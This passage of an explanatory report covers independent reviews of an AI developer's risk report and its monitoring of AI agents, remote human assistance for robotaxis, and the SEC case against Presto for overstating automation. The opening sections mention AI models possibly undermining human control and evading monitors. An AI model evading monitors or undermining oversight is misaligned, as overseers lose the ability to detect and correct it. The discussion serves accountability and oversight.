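- For the October review, METR relied solely on the internal *Risk Report*. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.
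- For the investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to share records from before and after the incidents and to let employees discuss confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

The October review depended on a document that Anthropic wrote. METR could spot a weak argument or a revealing example in it, but could not tell from the document alone whether Anthropic had omitted worse examples. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They noted that Anthropic had since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and they expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

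METR had greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

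The public did not see much of that evidence. In a companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Those redactions did not concern monitoring, but a company would also have good reason to keep some details of its monitoring secret, because a list of what the monitors miss would help people evade them. When evidence is withheld, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's.

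Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. For example, METR could accept the "low" risk rating while doubting much of the case for it.

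Companies could make more precise claims about monitoring. A company might state that it records 99 per cent of its agents' sessions, and that its reviewers find 80 per cent of harmful sessions planted as a test within a day of planting. An outside reviewer could choose the planted sessions, count how many the company found and publish the result without revealing how to avoid detection.

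## Robotaxis, drive-through ordering and the staff behind them

Companies can also describe a system as more automatic than it is. Presto Automation, an American restaurant-technology company, told investors that its software took drive-through orders without people, but workers in the Philippines and India were entering most of them.

Waymo calls its robotaxis fully autonomous. Nobody drives them, but staff in distant offices answer questions that the cars send. Waymo and its competitors have explained what these staff do, but not how often the cars need them.

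### How a car asks for advice

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere sends to a driverless vehicle. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and his office published their replies. Waymo's letter describes a process like this:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do so even if it could confidently proceed alone.
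2. Waymo's system gives the request to a free agent with training in that type of question.
3. The agent reviews the request, then answers the question or suggests a path.
4. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions. It usually resolves the question before the agent replies.
5. If the advice arrives in time, the driving software accepts or rejects it, and the agent moves on to another car's request.

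Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the car is clean. At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car stops and proposes a plan. An agent can approve the plan or replace it, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area.

Waymo's remote agents do not watch the cars continuously, so they do not have stop-at-any-time control. The car's software determines when to request their help. If it makes an error with high confidence, it sends no request, and the agents have no chance to correct the error.

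Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures that make large-scale secret remote driving implausible. The company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 200,000 hours, or about 17 hours for each hour of staff time. Agents also spend some of that time waiting for requests and dealing with the aftermath of crashes. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, for example, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

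### When a person can drive from elsewhere

In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Of the seven companies, only Tesla reported that its staff can do this. In its letter, Tesla described remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10.

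Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### What the companies would not tell Markey

Markey's findings appeared on 31 March in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff help. They gave different reasons:

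- Waymo and Tesla said that the information would reveal trade secrets.
- May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, added that companies do not measure these rates in a standard way, so comparing them could mislead people.
- Nuro wrote that full details could create security vulnerabilities or reveal confidential information.
- Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how well its software performs, partly because the car resolves most of them itself.

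The lack of a standard measure is a problem, but regulators could define one. Waymo's last argument is harder to accept, because Waymo cites a large fall in requests per mile as a sign of progress in the same letter, and if the trend is informative, the number probably is too. Motional disclosed more about what its requests involved. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, though these shares do not show whether the total has fallen.

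Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas staff, and about half of its remote staff work in the Philippines. Those workers need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local American road rules and reserves the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, also asked the Transportation Department to investigate overseas staff, so the concern extends beyond Markey's party.

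Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, objects to treating remote help as a shameful secret and would rather people saw it as a normal partnership between humans and machines. This is reasonable, and Waymo published an explanation of its remote assistance in 2024. But such a partnership is easier to judge when companies make public what the humans and the machines each do.

The letters also describe different working conditions. At Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which can conflict if an agent needs longer to look at a confusing scene.

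### How far a car travels during the delay

Markey also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 44 feet a second, which gives these distances:

| Company | Reported one-way delay, in milliseconds | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, typical | 100–140 | 4–6 feet |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 22 feet |
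| Waymo, US staff | 150 | 7 feet |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | 11 feet |
| Nuro | 200 | 9 feet |
| Motional, car to staff | 300 | 13 feet |
| Motional, staff to car | 80 | 4 feet |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 15 feet |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way and one second to react, a car going 30 miles an hour would travel 66 feet before it began to brake for a child who had stepped into the road. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, it would travel 22 feet. Markey's office cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

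The delay from distance matters less for advice because the car's own software can brake while the agent is thinking. If an answer takes five seconds, moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save about a fifth of a second. The five-second wait matters more because a pedestrian can walk 20 feet in that time. The advice may no longer be safe, so the car needs to check it before acting on it.

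### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that Aurora's system acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, promised that its car would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

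The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that followed dangerous advice in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo, which had nobody inside, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

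The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, including one that had been following the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

The companies' assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others, because software can check a person's advice well only if it has independent evidence about the same point. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait, as a Waymo did in one of the company's demonstration videos. But the Austin car had sent its question because its software could not answer it reliably. The car could have stayed put whatever the agent replied, but its sensor data was apparently too uncertain for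 the software to overrule a plain "No".

The car would probably have obeyed the law if it had asked no one and waited for the stop arms to fold away. The agent turned a safe action into a dangerous one, as a driver can by overriding a car that is behaving correctly.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent's location makes the overseas centres an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has not yet explained the wrong answer, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months. One wrong answer also does not show how often agents make mistakes, because that depends on how many similar questions they answered.

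Remote advice alone cannot explain the wider problem of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 such passings before Waymo recalled its cars in December, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). It is unclear how many involved a remote agent. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining another passing from 25 March.

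### Why the number of requests is not enough

How often a robotaxi requests human help doesn't by itself show how well it drives. Frequent requests may reflect weakness or just caution, and a car that never makes them may be excellent or may be driving past school buses without noticing them. The rate can also rise because a company enters a new city, even if its software hasn't changed. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's expansion to 15 US cities keeps exposing its cars to situations they aren't prepared for.

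Consider two invented fleets that each drive a million miles:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests a person answers in time | 2,000 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers the software rejects | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong answers the car follows | 5 | 20 |

Fleet B's cars request help a tenth as often but follow four times as many wrong answers. Neither column includes the mistakes that cars made without requesting help, which could outnumber all those included.

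Request rates are still useful for checking claims about autonomy. If a person has to answer a question on every trip, passengers depend on that person even if the software does all the steering. A company could report the rate for each type of request, how often an answer changed what the car did, and how often a later check found the answer wrong.

Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each sent a request that took 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and Waymo left one caller on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*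 (2026).

### California's rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. They separate two jobs, using definitions aligned with SAE's:

- A remote assistant gives information or advice, or a revised goal, to help the vehicle continue. The assistant must hold a valid driving licence and have training for the task.
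- A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time. The driver must have held a licence for three years and have no negligent-driving points. The manufacturer must tell the DMV when it may use remote driving and for which tasks.

Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop, and must follow instructions from emergency services. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies the staff requirements to commercial services as well as tests.

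Foreign licences count as valid, so Waymo can keep using staff in the Philippines. The rules limit working hours for remote drivers of heavy trucks but not for remote drivers of ordinary cars.

Manufacturers must report crashes, miles driven, certain system failures and vehicle immobilisations. Those testing vehicles must also report hard braking. The list in the Assembly's paper does not include how often staff help. An immobilisation occurs when a car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. This definition excludes most successful help, such as when an assistant's advice gets the car moving again.

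California used to require companies testing vehicles to report a related figure, the number of times the vehicles switched out of autonomous mode. The California DMV dropped these "disengagement" reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and did not offer "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The same objection applies to a bare count of requests for help, but less to a count of wrong answers that cars followed, which California does not ask for either.

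An incident like the one in Austin could be missing from California's regular data, because the car did not crash or get stuck. A police officer who saw it could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV. The notice carries no set penalty, but the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in the car.

Other governments have focused on blocked emergency vehicles. Texas will require licences and emergency plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A bill in Congress would set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and promised a bill covering delays, staff qualifications and reporting,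 according to a 2026 press release from his office.

*Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a stronger measure that Minneapolis is considering, an ordinance that would put a paid safety monitor inside each car. The monitor could intervene without waiting for a help request from the car, but would face the same problem as Uber's safety driver in Tempe, who had to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

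### Presto's order takers

Presto sold a product called Presto Voice to fast-food restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US securities regulator, explains how the original version of Presto's own technology worked from September 2022:

1. A customer spoke at the drive-through.
2. Software turned the speech into text.
3. A worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
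4. Software converted a confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

People entered every order in this version of Presto's product. Yet in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that its product eliminated "human order taking". In June 2023, it began testing a more advanced version, in which people still entered about 70 per cent of orders.

Presto's workers did an essential part of the task, whereas Waymo's agents answer occasional questions while the car drives. Presto's earlier units used another supplier's technology, and the company did not know in detail how much human help that system needed.

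Presto also advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by restaurant employees. If restaurant staff stepped in on 5 of 100 orders and workers abroad entered all 100, Presto could report a rate of 95 per cent even though every order needed human help.

A Presto executive warned in January 2023 that investors had not been told "AI is doing NONE of the work". That August, the company still said its product took more than 95 per cent of orders "without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*.

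Presto corrected its filings between October and December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In October it disclosed for the first time that off-site workers entered and corrected orders, but not how often. In November it said that over 70 per cent of orders needed a human agent, and in December it clarified that this applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version. At most of the others, every order needed one.

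The SEC found in its order of 14 January 2025 that Presto had made misleading statements to investors and lacked proper procedures for checking its filings. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same laws again but imposed no fine, and it took account of the company's financial condition, corrections and cooperation. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, calls the settlement non-monetary.

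By then Nasdaq had delisted Presto's shares, and an investor group had bought the company's assets and invested $18 million (Mira, 2025, *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*). Lawyers call such exaggeration "AI washing". Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) reported no sign at the time that the SEC's new leadership would stop pursuing it.

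### Protecting investors and protecting road users

Investor-protection law suits a case like Presto's because it does not require that anyone was hurt. Under the main provision the SEC used, it had to prove only negligence, not intent to deceive. Investors had good reason to care about the missing facts, since a company that pays a worker for each order cannot expand as cheaply as one whose software works alone.

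The same law would do much less about a robotaxi company that refuses to publish its help rates. The SEC would have to show a false statement, or an omission that made another statement misleading, about a fact that matters to investors. Waymo openly states that it employs remote agents. Wrong advice from an agent might matter a great deal to a pedestrian but have almost no effect on the share price of Waymo's parent, Alphabet.

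Road-safety regulators can act on what a car does, even if its maker has described it accurately. NHTSA opened its school-bus inquiry on 17 October 2025 after finding a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Less than eight weeks later, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In Presto's case, the order came more than three years after the first misleading statements, although the investigation had prompted corrections earlier.

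However, the Austin car passed the bus a month after that recall, following a person's mistake. An effective remedy may have to cover agents' training and the questions they receive, as well as the software. For example, Waymo could keep a car stopped until two agents had separately confirmed that a possible school bus was not loading children. This would delay some trips, but the total delay would be small if such questions were rare.

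Neither kind of law currently requires a company to publish how often people help. A rule requiring this would need to define help broadly, because if it counted only remote driving, Waymo could report a rate of zero while its agents answered questions around the clock. Presto similarly left its overseas workers out of its figure.
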